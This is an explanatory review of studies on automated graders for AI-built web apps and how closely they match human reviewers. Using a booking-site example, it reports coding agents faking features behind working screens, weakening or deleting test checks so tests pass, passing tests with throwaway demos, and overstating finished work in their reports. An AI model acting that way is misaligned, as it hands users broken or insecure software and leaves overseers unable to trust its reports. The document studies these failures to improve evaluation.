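A crowd vote records which build somebody liked, sometimes after a brief look. To test an automated grader more carefully, researchers recruit people, give them instructions and have them judge the same builds as the grader. Agreement in these studies ranges from 34% to 99%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the task, which may be to decide whether one step worked, pick the better of two builds, or rank whole models.

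### Single steps

On the village hall site, a single step might be to reload the page and check that Anna's booking is still there. Tran and colleagues tested graders on steps of this kind. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each build six of the Vibe Code Bench specifications, which gave 18 applications and 1,401 substeps. Three reviewers worked from shared instructions, after a practice question. Two of the three tested each application by hand, without knowing which model had built it or what the other reviewer had decided. Four models then operated the browser agent on the same steps:

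| Grader | Agreement with the human reviewers |
|---|---|
| Another reviewer | 88.6% to 93.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.1% |

The best model disagreed with people on 13.6% of the steps, slightly more often than two people disagreed with each other (6.4% to 11.4%).

GPT-5.2 agreed with people less often than a coin toss would. It may have failed nearly every step, in which case it would have agreed with people only about as often as they marked a step as failed. It probably often stopped early, since it cost about 9 cents per workflow, against $1.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.2 was among the four best builders on the benchmark, so a model that builds well doesn't necessarily grade well. A poor fit between the model and the browser tool may also be to blame. Vals AI says it took some engineering to get its browser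 agent to agree closely with people.

The other three models agreed with one another on 86.4% to 87.8% of the steps. If people and models all made mistakes independently, each of these models would be wrong on about one step in ten, and any two would agree on only about 82% of steps. The higher agreement suggests that two models share roughly 40% of their mistakes. If so, the second model that Vibe Code Bench now uses to review failed checks will repeat some of the first one's errors.

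Zhong and colleagues report 99% agreement for ViBench, which means their grader and human experts differed on only about 11 of 1,082 steps. Two people did not agree that often on Vibe Code Bench. Either the ViBench steps must leave much less room for interpretation, or the way the experts judged them must have kept their verdicts close to the grader's. The grader also reads exact values from the page, which would help. But the two percentages can't establish which grader is better, because the steps, applications and reviewers all differ.

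### What the reviewers could see

In October 2026 Nukrai and colleagues published an audit of EvoWeb's grader in which the evidence available to reviewers made a large difference. The grader is a browser agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and marks each test as a pass, a partial pass or a failure. The researchers randomly drew 300 test runs, 100 each from tests of new features, tests of how new features work with older ones, and tests of earlier features. Engineers then marked each run without seeing the agent's verdict. They had the request, the test, the agent's screenshots and a record of its actions, and they opened the application if the screenshots weren't enough.

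| How the engineers judged | Test runs | Agreement with the grader |
|---|---|---|
| From the agent's screenshots and actions | 261 | 95.0% |
| By inspecting the application | 39 | 38.5% |
| All | 300 | 87.7% (kappa 0.72) |

The engineers opened the application only when the evidence was unclear, so the 39 runs are not a random sample, and the low figure doesn't mean that the grader is usually wrong when somebody checks properly. The 95% measures whether the grader read its evidence as a person would, but it is little help in judging whether the grader gathered the right evidence.

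Suppose the grader tries to book the hall as Ben from 10:00, when Anna's booking starts. The site refuses, and the grader passes the check. An engineer who sees the screenshot of the refusal will agree, but a user who tries 10:30 might get a booking because the site compares only starting times. The engineers found navigation errors by the agent only in runs where they opened the application. This fits the concern that screenshots alone can hide errors, although those runs had also already looked doubtful.

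The full set of verdicts shows what kind of disagreement occurred:

| Engineers' verdict | Grader: fail | Grader: partial | Grader: pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 48 | 7 | 7 |
| Partial | 5 | 11 | 10 |
| Pass | 4 | 4 | 204 |

In 26 of the 37 disagreements between the grader and the engineers, one side chose "partial". In the other 11, one side chose "pass" and the other "fail". The disagreements have little effect on a benchmark average, because a partial pass counts as half a point and the errors mostly cancel out. The grader's average score was only 0.023 higher than the engineers'.

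The top row matters most to anyone who relies on a single verdict. Of the 62 tests that the engineers marked as failed, the grader passed seven outright (11%). Because the sample has so few failures, the true rate could plausibly be between about 6% and 21%.

The grader was also lenient on tests that combine a new feature with an older one, giving an average of 0.770 where the engineers gave 0.720. On tests of new features alone, the grader's average was 0.770 and the engineers' was 0.775. In this sample, combining features was harder for the builders by the engineers' marks, but not by the grader's. Combined features are still the hardest kind of test in EvoWeb's main results, but those results may understate how much harder they are.

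### Single items on a rubric

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests model judges on one rubric item at a time. The coding part of its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 843 items. Each asks a yes-or-no question about the record of an agent's work in an existing project, such as whether the agent followed the project's rules or used its tools correctly. The records average 49,400 tokens, about as long as a short novel. Unlike a grader that operates a page, the judge only reads the record and can't run anything.

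Two groups of people labelled every item independently. They agreed on 90.4% across the whole benchmark, which also includes research reports (kappa 0.81), and then resolved the remaining cases. These are the scores on the coding items in June 2026, measured by balanced accuracy, which gives met and unmet items equal weight:

| Grader | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, before they resolved disagreements | 90.5 |
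| GPT-5.4 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model | 72.3 |

The best judge nearly matched the people. However, the researchers had removed about 6% of the source material because those criteria were ambiguous, subjective or impossible to check from the record. The criteria for a village hall site would include some like these.

Judges with similar scores made different mistakes. GPT-5.4 was strict on the coding items and often treated an optional condition as a requirement. A strict judge might fail a site for sending no confirmation when the criterion is only that members can book a free slot. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more permissive and sometimes accepted part of a requirement as the whole. For example, they might pass a site where members can book but not cancel, even if the criterion includes both. The mistakes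 of any two of these models overlapped by only 20.6% on average.

The instructions and the procedure also affected the results. Peng, Qi and colleagues tried several variations on a fifth of the items:

- A stricter prompt raised the score of Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and lowered that of Kimi K2.6 by 9.2, so an instruction that helps one judge can hurt another.
- When a judge had to check four or five items in one call, every model they tested lost accuracy, often by ten points or more.
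- Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict helped, but most of the gain came from the first three to five votes.

Repeated votes correct a judge that wavers. They don't help when the judge makes the same mistake every time.

### How 93% can mean very little

Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, took their tasks from real sessions with coding agents. Their judge collects evidence from the source code and from running the result, and grades each build from 0 to 2 on 11 criteria. To validate it, two developers independently graded 56 builds. A third person then reviewed their scores and reasons, looked at each build and set the final grade. The study, from November 2026, reports two very different measures of agreement with those final grades:

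| | Judge | Average of the two developers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on whether a grade is above 0 | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Kappa on the full scale from 0 to 2, averaged over the criteria | 0.17 | 0.54 |

The judge is as good as a person by the first measure but hardly better than chance by the second. The first measure covers only whether the build is at least partly acceptable on a criterion, which is very easy to agree on when almost every build is.

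Kappa removes this advantage and also takes into account the difference between a 1 and a 2. On robustness, the judge's kappa was exactly 0.000, probably because the judge gave all 56 builds the same grade. On whether the code runs, the most objective criterion, the judge's kappa was 0.29 and the developers' was 0.76.

The comparison favors the human graders, because the person who set the final grades had seen theirs. Comparing the graders directly is fairer. The two developers had an average kappa of 0.34 with each other, compared with 0.14 between the judge and the developers. The developers' agreement with each other was also low, and on readability it was zero, so part of the problem is that the criteria are hard for anyone to apply consistently.

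Shi and colleagues conclude that the judge can partly replace human grading. The evidence supports using it for broad averages, since its grades were neither clearly too high nor too low overall, but not for deciding between two builds based on one grade on one criterion.

### Choosing the better of two builds

Many graders pick the better build instead of checking requirements. WebDevJudge is the most detailed study of this task. In it, Li and colleagues had experts compare 654 pairs of web pages using rubric trees. The experts preferred the first page in 269 pairs and the second in 276, and called 109 pairs ties. The researchers then gave the same pairs to 17 models. Each model received the request, the code of both pages and, if it could process images, a screenshot of each page as it first appeared. It scored each page from 1 to 5 on functionality, interface, code and interactivity, and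 the page with the higher total won.

The models did this in two ways, either scoring each page in a separate call or scoring both together:

| Judge, October 2025 | Pages scored separately | Pages scored together |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.9% | 70.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.2% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.3% | 65.8% |
| People | not tested | 84.6% |

Seeing both pages together raised agreement with the experts by more than eight percentage points on average. A judge that scores village hall sites one at a time may give a 4 for interactivity a different meaning on each site. With two sites in view, it only has to detect that one calendar responds and the other doesn't. When judges scored pages separately, a rubric of yes-or-no items worked much better than the scale from 1 to 5. When they saw both pages, the form of the instructions made little difference, and a plain request to choose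 the better page worked about as well as more detailed instructions.

Ties account for part of the gap between models and people. A judge that adds up many scores will seldom get exactly equal totals, and a judge that never calls a tie can be right on at most 83.3% of this set. If GPT-4.1 never called a tie, it picked the right page in 84% of the pairs that had a winner. The true figure is somewhere between 70% and 84%, still below that of the two experts, who chose the same winner more than 90% of the time in the smaller trials, excluding ties.

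The researchers also withheld some of the evidence, which shows what the judges relied on when they compared pages together:

| Judge | Screenshots only | Code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.6% | 69.6% | 70.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.5% | 67.6% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1% | 64.5% | 65.8% |

The code helped judges agree with people far more than a screenshot of the first screen did. For judges that scored pages separately, adding the screenshot to the code sometimes lowered agreement slightly. People may still care about appearance, but a single screenshot shows little of what matters about a site, while the code at least refers to the pages, windows and messages that appear later.

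### Judges that favour a position

A judge comparing two builds may prefer one because of its position in the prompt. Li and colleagues tested this by swapping the order of the pages, having instructed the judges to ignore it. Asked directly for the better page, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in 16.7% of the pairs, and in 15.8% of all pairs it chose whichever page came second. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its verdict in about 10% of the pairs and did not strongly favor either position.

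GPT-4.1's agreement with the experts changed by only 0.3 points after the swap. Its bias toward the second page helped on pairs where that page was better and hurt on the others, and the two groups were almost the same size. An overall agreement rate can therefore hide a large bias. If a new model's build were always shown second, its win rate would be about seven or eight percentage points higher than in random order.

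Asking the model to judge each pair in both orders, and calling it a tie if the answers differ, removes most of the problem but doubles the number of model calls. Li and colleagues did not use this correction for their main results because they wanted to measure how well the models judge in a single attempt.

### Code readers pass too much, browser agents fail too much

Reading the code and using the page produce opposite mistakes. To measure them, Li and colleagues assembled 502 single tasks, each with a web page, something to do on it and an expected result. People had labelled whether the task was possible. Two language models answered from the code alone, and UI-TARS-1.5, a model that operates screens, tried the task on the page. The published precision and recall imply that about 279 of the tasks were possible and 223 were not, which gives approximately these errors:

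| Grader | Accuracy | False passes, of 223 impossible tasks | False failures, of 279 possible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reading the code | 75.1% | 97 (43%) | 28 (10%) |
| DeepSeek-V3, reading the code | 73.7% | 114 (51%) | 18 (6%) |
| UI-TARS-1.5, using the page | 75.1% | 42 (19%) | 83 (30%) |

GPT-4.1 and UI-TARS-1.5 have the same accuracy but make very different errors. GPT-4.1 finds the function that should refuse Ben's booking and passes the site because the code looks sensible, even if nothing ever calls the function. UI-TARS-1.5 can't work the date picker, so it reports that members can't book. If a model is trained on these grades, GPT-4.1's errors are more harmful, because nearly half of the broken features would earn a reward.

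All three automated graders also failed to accept an equivalent feature with different wording, although their instructions told them to. The request was for a page where people rate several aspects of a talk, including a row called "Demonstration". The page had a row called "Presentation" that did the same job, and the human graders accepted it.

Because the two graders make opposite errors, combining them should do better. One combined rule passed an interactive requirement if either the code reader or the browser agent passed it. Agreement with the experts on which page was better rose from 65.0% to 66.2% for GPT-4.1 and from 66.3% to 67.6% for DeepSeek-V3. Each gain is eight or nine pairs out of 654, so it could be luck. The rule corrects some wrong failures, but it also keeps every false pass that either grader makes. For a training reward, requiring both graders to pass a feature would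 be safer, though it would fail more sound builds.

A browser agent working through a full rubric tree agreed with people 60.6% of the time, no better than GPT-4.1, which agreed 60.9% of the time when it read the code and scored pages separately. Li and colleagues attribute this to accumulating errors. The planning model wrote tests that were too vague or too specific, and the agent then misread some of the results.

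### What newer judges have to match

Every judge in WebDevJudge dates from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are surely better. EvoWeb's audit shows that a 2026 model usually agrees with people about what its evidence shows. There is less evidence on how well newer judges compare pairs of builds, but *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (October 2026) introduced 6,858 pairs from Code Arena that can be used to test them. Each pair includes the request, both websites, the full record of how the two agents worked, and the user's vote.

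The researchers kept only pairs where both sites built successfully, the two differed by at least 5% of their characters, and the user spent between one and ten minutes on them. They also removed every tie. Without ties, guessing gets 50% instead of about 40%, which makes a judge look better than it would on WebDevJudge. But leaving out sites that don't build lowers the judge's score, because those are the easiest decisions.

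Each reference label is also only one person's vote. In Li and colleagues' trial, experts chose the same winner as the original arena voter only 77.4% of the time. A judge that always agreed with experts might therefore score not much above 80% on the new set, though the one-minute minimum should remove some careless votes. A judge that scored 90% would have learned to predict arena voters, which is useful for climbing a leaderboard but is not the same as identifying the better application.

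Agreement also depends on how far apart the builds are, since almost any judge can tell a working calendar from a blank page. Liu and colleagues' WebCraftBench therefore groups the human comparisons by the size of the gap between the two automated scores and reports an agreement rate for each group. This is more useful than one overall rate because it shows developers how large a gap has to be before they can trust it.

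### Ranking models

Averages over many builds can put models in a sensible order even when the judge is often wrong about single builds. *The Verification Horizon* reports the clearest case. The Qwen team's checklist judge reads the code and looks at screenshots, then marks an average of 25.9 items per task. More than a third of the items concern functions, and the rest cover content, appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality. The team compared its scores with human judgments of eight models on 671 web tasks, and also counted how often it matched people on 15,698 individual comparisons:

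| Judge and prompt | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau | Individual comparisons matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus, default | 0.810 | 0.714 | 40.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus, strict | 0.810 | 0.714 | 41.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Max, default | 0.905 | 0.786 | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Max, strict | 0.905 | 0.786 | 36.1% |

Qwen3.6-Max ranked the models better than the other judge but matched fewer of the individual comparisons. Its advantage in ranking comes down to one pair of models. Eight models form 28 pairs, and a tau of 0.786 means that the judge put three of them in the wrong order, while 0.714 means four. With only eight models, the 95% interval around a rho of 0.81 is also wide, from roughly 0.25 to 0.96.

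The low match rates are harder to explain, but ties are probably responsible. A judge that guessed between a win for either side and a tie would match people on about a third of comparisons, but it could not rank the models this well. If people call half of the comparisons ties, a judge that always names a winner and is right on 80% of the rest would match people on 40% overall. The judge may also produce ties by giving two good builds the same high score. That would explain why the strict prompt, which spread the scores out, raised the match rate by one or two points without changing the ranking.

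A small calculation shows how averaging hides mistakes. Suppose people prefer model A's build to model B's on 70% of the tasks, and a judge picks the same winner as people 65% of the time. The judge will prefer A on

$$0.70 \times 0.65 + 0.30 \times 0.35 = 0.56$$

of the tasks. Over 671 tasks, chance moves such a share by about two percentage points, so the judge will almost certainly put A first. But if people prefer A on only 55% of the tasks, the judge's share is 51.5%, and it will put B first about one time in five. The same judge is dependable for models that are far apart and unreliable for close ones.

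The calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes affect both models equally. Averaging doesn't remove a bias towards one model's style, and judges can share such a bias. The two Qwen judges ranked the models almost identically (a tau of at least 0.93) but agreed less well with people. Agreement between two judges is therefore weak evidence that either is right, especially if the same company made both.

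Agreement among judges from different companies is more informative. Nukrai and colleagues regraded their runs with judges from OpenAI, Zhipu and Alibaba. The average score across eight builders fell from 0.579 under the original judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to 0.457 under Alibaba's Qwen3.5, but each new judge reversed the order of only two or three of the 28 pairs of builders. All the reversals were among three builders that the original judge had scored within 0.015 of one another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not favour its own builds, which ranked lower under its judging than under two of the other judges. As with the visual judges in Vision2Web, the scores shifted but the order mostly stayed the same.

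*The Verification Horizon* also says its checklists make the judge agree more closely with people. The published comparison varies the judge model and the strictness of the prompt but doesn't include a judge without a checklist, so it doesn't test that claim.

### Why the same judge scores 66% and 91%

Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with experts on 65.8% of pairs in WebDevJudge and with engineers on 91.0% in ArtifactsBench, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. In ArtifactsBench, the model had better evidence, including screenshots taken during and after an interaction, and the pairs were probably easier, since some paired a broken page with a working one. WebDevJudge excluded pages that failed to load, and its experts could call a tie.

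A rough way to compare studies is to ask how far a judge gets from the score of a grader that knows nothing towards the score of a person. In WebDevJudge, always choosing the second page would be right 42.2% of the time. People reach 84.6% and GPT-4.1 reaches 70.3%, which is about two thirds of the way. The same calculation is possible for two other studies that include a human figure:

| Study | Knows nothing | Best judge | People | Distance covered |
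|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuVerBench, coding items (balanced accuracy) | 50 | 89.4 | 90.5 | 97% |
| WebDevJudge, pairs of pages (agreement) | 42.2 | 70.3 | 84.6 | 66% |
| Trace2Eval, graded criteria (kappa) | 0 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 42% |

The judges differ in age, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the task, but the order is plausible. Judges agree with people most on narrow yes-or-no questions after the ambiguous ones have been removed, and least when they grade quality on a scale.

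EvoWeb is not in the table because each of its test runs has only one human label, so agreement between people can't be measured. Its grader matches those labels 87.7% of the time, well above the 70.7% that a grader would get by passing everything. But without a second label, we can't tell how many of the remaining disagreements are grader errors and how many are cases where people would also disagree.

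Detailed instructions can raise every measure of agreement between automated graders and people without making the grades better, because a person and a model who follow the same bad criterion will agree perfectly. For example, if a criterion requires a red message when a user clicks a taken slot, both will fail a booking site that greys out taken slots instead.

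## How can an app pass its checks without really working?

An agent can easily build a faked feature, which looks complete on screen but lacks the behaviour behind it. A grader that checks only the screens can pass the build and still agree closely with human reviewers, if they looked at the same screens.

The app-building service Replit has its agent test its own work for this reason. In *Enabling Agent 3 to Self-Test at Scale with REPL-Based Verification*, Zhong, Zhao and Carelli call these features "Potemkin interfaces". Replit's users often can't catch the problem themselves. According to a summary by the conference organiser AI Engineer, Replit's Michele Catasta said in a talk that the company can't expect its users to supervise software development.

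### Five fakes on the village hall site

In the simplest fake, Anna clicks Book and sees "Your booking is confirmed", but the button's code only displays that message. *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop that shows "Discount applied!" without displaying or saving the new total. To expose this fake, the grader has to ignore the message and look for the booking itself. It can also block the request that saves the booking and click Book again. If the confirmation still appears, the app shows it whether or not the booking was saved.

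In another fake, the booking appears in the calendar but exists only in the open page, so a reload erases it. Vir and colleagues saw this in a speaker scheduler made with Lovable, which lost both the speakers and the schedule. If the site stores bookings in Anna's own browser, they survive a reload, and the test needs a second user in a separate session to expose the fake. The grader also has to check that the right data came back. In image galleries from three systems, saved favourites survived a reload but pointed to different pictures, because the code had stored the pictures' positions instead of their identities.

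The app can also fill the calendar from a fixed list in its code, where the yoga club has the hall every Saturday at ten. A test that only looks for a taken slot will pass. The grader can catch this by making up a booking during the test, such as one for the "Quince Society" from 14:00 to 17:00, and checking that the same details appear in Ben's session.

Now suppose the hall charges a deposit. The payment form takes a card number, shows a spinning wheel for two seconds and displays "Paid" without charging the card. Reloading the page or viewing the booking as a second user won't reveal this, because the site may really save the booking and mark it as paid. The grader has to check the payment company's test account for a payment of the right amount. Recording the browser's network traffic is less reliable, because the site's server may contact the payment company directly. An easier test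 is to enter a card number that the company's test system always declines, which a fake form will usually accept.

Finally, the login may accept any password. A test in which Anna signs up, signs out and signs in again with the right password would still pass. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, found a public application whose login looked up the email address but never checked the password. The code had a comment to add the check once the database had a password field. Trying to sign in with a wrong password would have exposed the fault.

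### What the checks cost, and whom they wrongly fail

Most of these checks add only a few steps to a browser test. At Vibe Code Bench's current grading costs, each extra step adds about two cents. The other checks need access to more than the screen:

| Check | Extra cost | An honest site that it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reload | One or two steps | The site returns to its home page, and the tester doesn't go back to the calendar |
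| Second user, second session | About five steps | The caretaker must approve a booking before other members see it |
| Values chosen during the test | Almost nothing | The site accepts only groups on the hall's register |
| Forced server error | Software that intercepts the page's requests | The site shows the booking at once and keeps trying to save it |
| Stored data or network traffic | Access to the database or a recording, and a model to interpret it | The site keeps its bookings in an outside calendar service |
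| Reading the code | Up to millions of tokens | The code includes sample data that only its tests use |

Deng and colleagues' security audit gives an idea of the upper end of token use. It was unusually thorough, with four separate audits of each of 200 applications, and used 2.85 billion tokens, or about 14 million per application.

Reading code can be much cheaper when the question is narrow. In Vir and colleagues' system, a user clicks on parts of the page to state a rule, such as "the Apply button must change the total, and the new total must survive a reload". A program then traces the possible paths through the code without running it. It found all 30 faults that the researchers planted in four applications, with no false alarms, while the best general model, Claude Opus 4.7, found 26. The comparison favours the system, because each planted fault broke a rule that somebody had already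 written in its language. Only 11 of the 23 naturally occurring faults in their earlier study fitted that language. The method also can't check an outside service's response or detect two members booking in the same second.

Some builds leave out real storage and payments on purpose. *CUA-Gym* (2026) describes a set of practice websites for training agents that operate computers. The sites have no login, keep their data only for the session and use stand-ins for services such as payment. They would fail nearly every check in the table, although they do what their makers intended. A grader should therefore apply each check only where the request calls for the behaviour. A request for a "booking site" clearly calls for lasting, shared bookings but not clearly for card payments, so a form labelled "demo payment" may be honest.

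### How common are faked features?

Nobody appears to have measured this well, and the existing figures cover only parts of the question. A good study would take a random sample of finished-looking features from current builds and have people test each one in the ways described above.

The closest is FullStack-Bench, a benchmark by Lu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *FullStack-Agent*. In its server tests, a model sends requests straight to the site's server and decides from the replies whether a function works. The benchmark also records what happens in the database, and its stricter score counts a pass only if that activity fits the request. The researchers compared six agent systems running the same model, Qwen3-Coder-480B from 2025, and explicitly told the existing systems to build a server side:

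| Agent system | Server tests passed | Passed with valid database activity | Share of passes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FullStack-Dev | 83.4% | 77.8% | 7% |
| WebGen-Agent | 67.2% | 39.6% | 41% |
| OpenHands | 64.9% | 35.8% | 45% |
| Qwen-Code | 59.3% | 25.8% | 56% |
| TDDev | 41.2% | 10.8% | 74% |
| Bolt.diy | 35.9% | 12.7% | 65% |

Five of the six systems lost between 41% and 74% of their passes. Lu and colleagues report that these systems often used made-up data instead of a real server side. In a separate test of the database tables, Qwen-Code met 68.4% of the data requirements, which suggests that it often created suitable tables but answered requests without using them.

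Not every lost pass is a fake, because a working site may answer some requests without the database and the judge makes mistakes, although human checkers supported 94% of a sample of its server verdicts. The share of passes lost also depends heavily on the software around the model. FullStack-Dev, the researchers' own system, sends real requests to the server while it builds, and it lost only 7%. In tests that use the app through its screen, the database condition removed only 5% to 11% of passes, probably because many on-screen actions, such as opening a menu, need no database.

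The stricter score can reverse a conclusion. Lu and colleagues trained a smaller model on 2,000 coding sessions generated directly from website requests. Its ordinary server score rose from 45.5% to 50.7%, but its score with valid database activity fell from 38.7% to 33.6%.

Commercial app builders have a similar problem. Saxena, Trivedi and Jyothi tested six platforms in three business domains for *SWE-WebDevBench*, a May 2026 benchmark. They describe polished screens that hid missing or broken servers and databases as pervasive. No platform scored above 60% for engineering quality or 65% for security, and the lowest score for handling simultaneous use was 6%. Because they tested only 18 combinations of platform and domain, they say their findings describe this sample and need confirming in a larger study. The scores also combine many faults, so they don't show how often features were faked.

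Vir and colleagues' count has a different gap. They found their 23 faults in 12 applications, but didn't count how many features worked.

Figures from AI laboratories tend to concern what agents report about their work. According to *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a summary by the technology consultancy Digital Applied, Anthropic's June 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) put the rate of dishonest code summaries at 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. That is a large improvement in honesty, but it doesn't show how many features work, because an agent can honestly report that it has left a placeholder.

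### Deception, shortcut or mistake?

Suppose the village hall's login accepts any password. The agent may have knowingly presented an unfinished login as a working one. It may have taken a shortcut because it interpreted an eight-word request as asking for a demonstration. Or it may have put off the password check and lost track of it. The code can be identical in all three cases, so determining the cause requires other evidence.

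Deng and colleagues took 70 security faults from real projects, restored each project to its state before the fault appeared, and had an agent build the same function again. They tried eight setups, three times each. With a short, non-expert request and the model GPT-5.6 Terra, the fault came back in 25.7% of runs. When the request also said that the code should be production-ready, the rate fell to 11.0%. For faults that came from designing for a quick demonstration, it fell from 31.0% to 11.9%. When a few extra words are enough to get the proper version, it is more likely that the agent took a shortcut under the vague request than that it was unable to do the work.

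More detail in the request did not always help. Detailed technical instructions raised the overall rate to 45.7%. Deng and colleagues interpret the records as showing that the agents followed these instructions more literally and used less of their own judgment.

The agent's working record can show whether it knew about the problem. In 90 of the 434 runs in which the fault returned (20.7%), the agent had explicitly recognised the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway. This doesn't establish deception, because the agent often left a warning, a comment or a recommendation instead of a fix. A clear warning in the closing message is honest, but a comment in the code informs only another programmer, not the hall's secretary, who will never open the file. Agents are sometimes told to write such comments. Guo and colleagues, for example, tell agents building web applications to choose the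 simplest reasonable reading of an ambiguous requirement and explain it in a code comment.

Comparing the agent's closing message with the record of what it did gives the best evidence. In the procedure from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the reviewer collects every statement the agent made to the user about what it had done or verified, and checks each against the commands and results in the record. Some agents express certainty about things they never tested, while others leave out errors they saw or report work that never happened. Reporting "all working" straight after a failed test is strong evidence of deception, but reporting it after a test that covered too little is more likely a mistake.

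Many false reports seem to be of this milder kind. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3% of the unfaithful claims overstated the task's success, and the largest group described unfinished work as complete. One agent had to replace a text field with a dropdown list. It changed one form, saw the project build successfully and reported that all changes were in place, but other controls on the same page still used text fields.

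The cause can remain unclear even when the conversation is available. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which analysed 20,574 real sessions, describes a developer who asked an agent to recheck a feature item by item. The agent reported that all 10 tasks were complete, but the feature then failed in use because a database column was missing. The paper lists the cause as "Cannot Determine".

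A grader can fail a feature without knowing the cause, but it should never accept the agent's report as proof that the feature works. Mancas and Mancas (2026), in *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database*, sent corrections for a school-trips application to Google AI Studio, which replied that everything was "fully implemented, verified and successfully compiled". But Microsoft Access couldn't open the backup files, and editing a database query didn't change its results. After another round of corrections, the tool again replied that everything was complete and verified, but one function was still missing from the reports.

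### Tests that pass because the outside world is an imitation

Developers often replace an outside service with a mock, a stand-in that returns preset responses, to make tests fast and cheap. For the village hall site, a mock email service might return "sent" for every message, so the test of the confirmation email would pass even if the site had the wrong password for the real service.

*When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes an exam-grading application that one developer built with an AI assistant. Four of its features passed the full test suite and an automated run through the interface, then failed in use. A document preview showed an error because real browsers block the method it used. Another feature produced nothing because a length limit cut off the language model's answer, which the tests missed because they used a mock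 model.

In the most serious defect, changes to one exam appeared in another because of a hidden assumption about how the program identified questions. Several hundred tests passed before a person noticed the defect on screen. Replacing the mocks with real services wouldn't have caught it.

Agents can also make their own tests less demanding. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) compared agent-written tests with reference tests. Among the faults in how the agents used mocks, 66.7% in Java and 81.5% in Python were missing or incorrect checks on how the program used the mocked service. Agents often got a failing test to pass by weakening or removing such a check. On the village hall site, an agent might still test that an email goes out but no longer check that it goes to Ben. All the agents ran on DeepSeek models, so agents using other models may do better.

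Passing the agent's own tests is weak evidence that its work is right. In *FeatureArc* (2026), where agents add features to software in stages, 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new feature, compared with 50.4% of all stages.

Even independent tests can pass without the requested program doing anything. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents that could use the tests while they worked passed them with a throwaway demonstration and left the requested library unused or missing. The study used a no-op ablation to detect this, which replaces a component with one that does nothing and reruns the tests. If the tests still pass, they never depended on the component. For the village hall, a grader could disable the code that refuses overlapping bookings and repeat the double-booking test. This takes one more test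 run, but a pass needs careful interpretation. A site whose database also refuses overlaps would still pass, even though it would be safer than most.

### Security faults behind working screens

A site can have real storage, real payments and genuine tests, and still be unsafe in ways that ordinary user journeys don't reveal. For example, a test may confirm that Anna can view, change and cancel her own bookings without checking whether she can open Ben's by changing the 118 at the end of her booking's web address to 117.

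Deng and colleagues looked for faults of this kind in a random sample of 200 publicly online, open-source applications that Claude Code or Lovable had written almost entirely. After automated audits, an agent tried harmless versions of the attacks, and two of the researchers confirmed each remaining fault. They found 1,186 vulnerabilities, and 91% of the applications had at least one. About two thirds of the vulnerabilities were of high or critical severity. In 64% of the applications, the checks on what each user may see or change were missing or incomplete.

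More than half of the faults (55.5%) broke a security rule that the user hadn't mentioned, such as the rule that passwords be stored in scrambled form. Another 224, or 19%, came from demo designs or unfinished temporary code, like the login without a password check. These 224 are faked security features, but the 19% is a share of known faults, not of all features. The applications also vary in popularity and purpose, and people don't necessarily rely on a site just because it is public on GitHub.

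*Context Before Code* (2026) reports a similar pattern from building two systems: role checks and the rules that separate users' data were usually missing unless the developers had specified them. Benchmarks can miss such omissions too. For example, the social network workflows by Tran and colleagues do not check whether members can delete each other's posts.

Using a stronger model does not reliably prevent these faults. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, they came back in 26.2% of runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and 25.7% with the less capable Terra. Asking the agent to review its own changes lowered the rate only to 23.8%. A set of reusable security instructions lowered it to 11.9%, but none of the eight setups removed every fault.

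A browser test can cover the most common type of fault with a few extra steps. The grader notes the URL of Anna's booking, signs in as Ben in another session, opens that URL and tries to cancel the booking. The site should refuse. It may still let Ben see the booking, because some halls publish a calendar with every group's name on it. A check that forbids viewing would therefore fail a working site, unless the request asks for privacy.

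## What happens when a model is trained against these graders?

If a grader accepts one faked booking page during evaluation, one site gets a score it doesn't deserve, which hardly affects an average over hundreds of builds. When the same grader supplies the scores for training, the model becomes more likely to build that kind of page again. The next round of training starts from that model, so the mistake can end up shaping most of what it produces.

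### Keeping the best attempts

The simplest way to train on grades is rejection sampling fine-tuning, in which the developer scores a model's attempts and trains only on those that pass. The filter mainly needs to avoid passing bad sites, because wrongly discarding a good one wastes only the resources used to build it.

Suppose a model builds 100 village hall websites, of which 30 are sound. A lenient grader passes all 30 sound sites and 20 broken ones. A strict grader passes 12 sound sites and one broken one. The lenient grader gives 80 correct verdicts and the strict grader 81, but if the passed sites become training examples, 60% of the lenient grader's examples are sound, compared with 92% of the strict grader's. However, the developer needs almost four times as many builds to collect the same number of examples with the strict grader.

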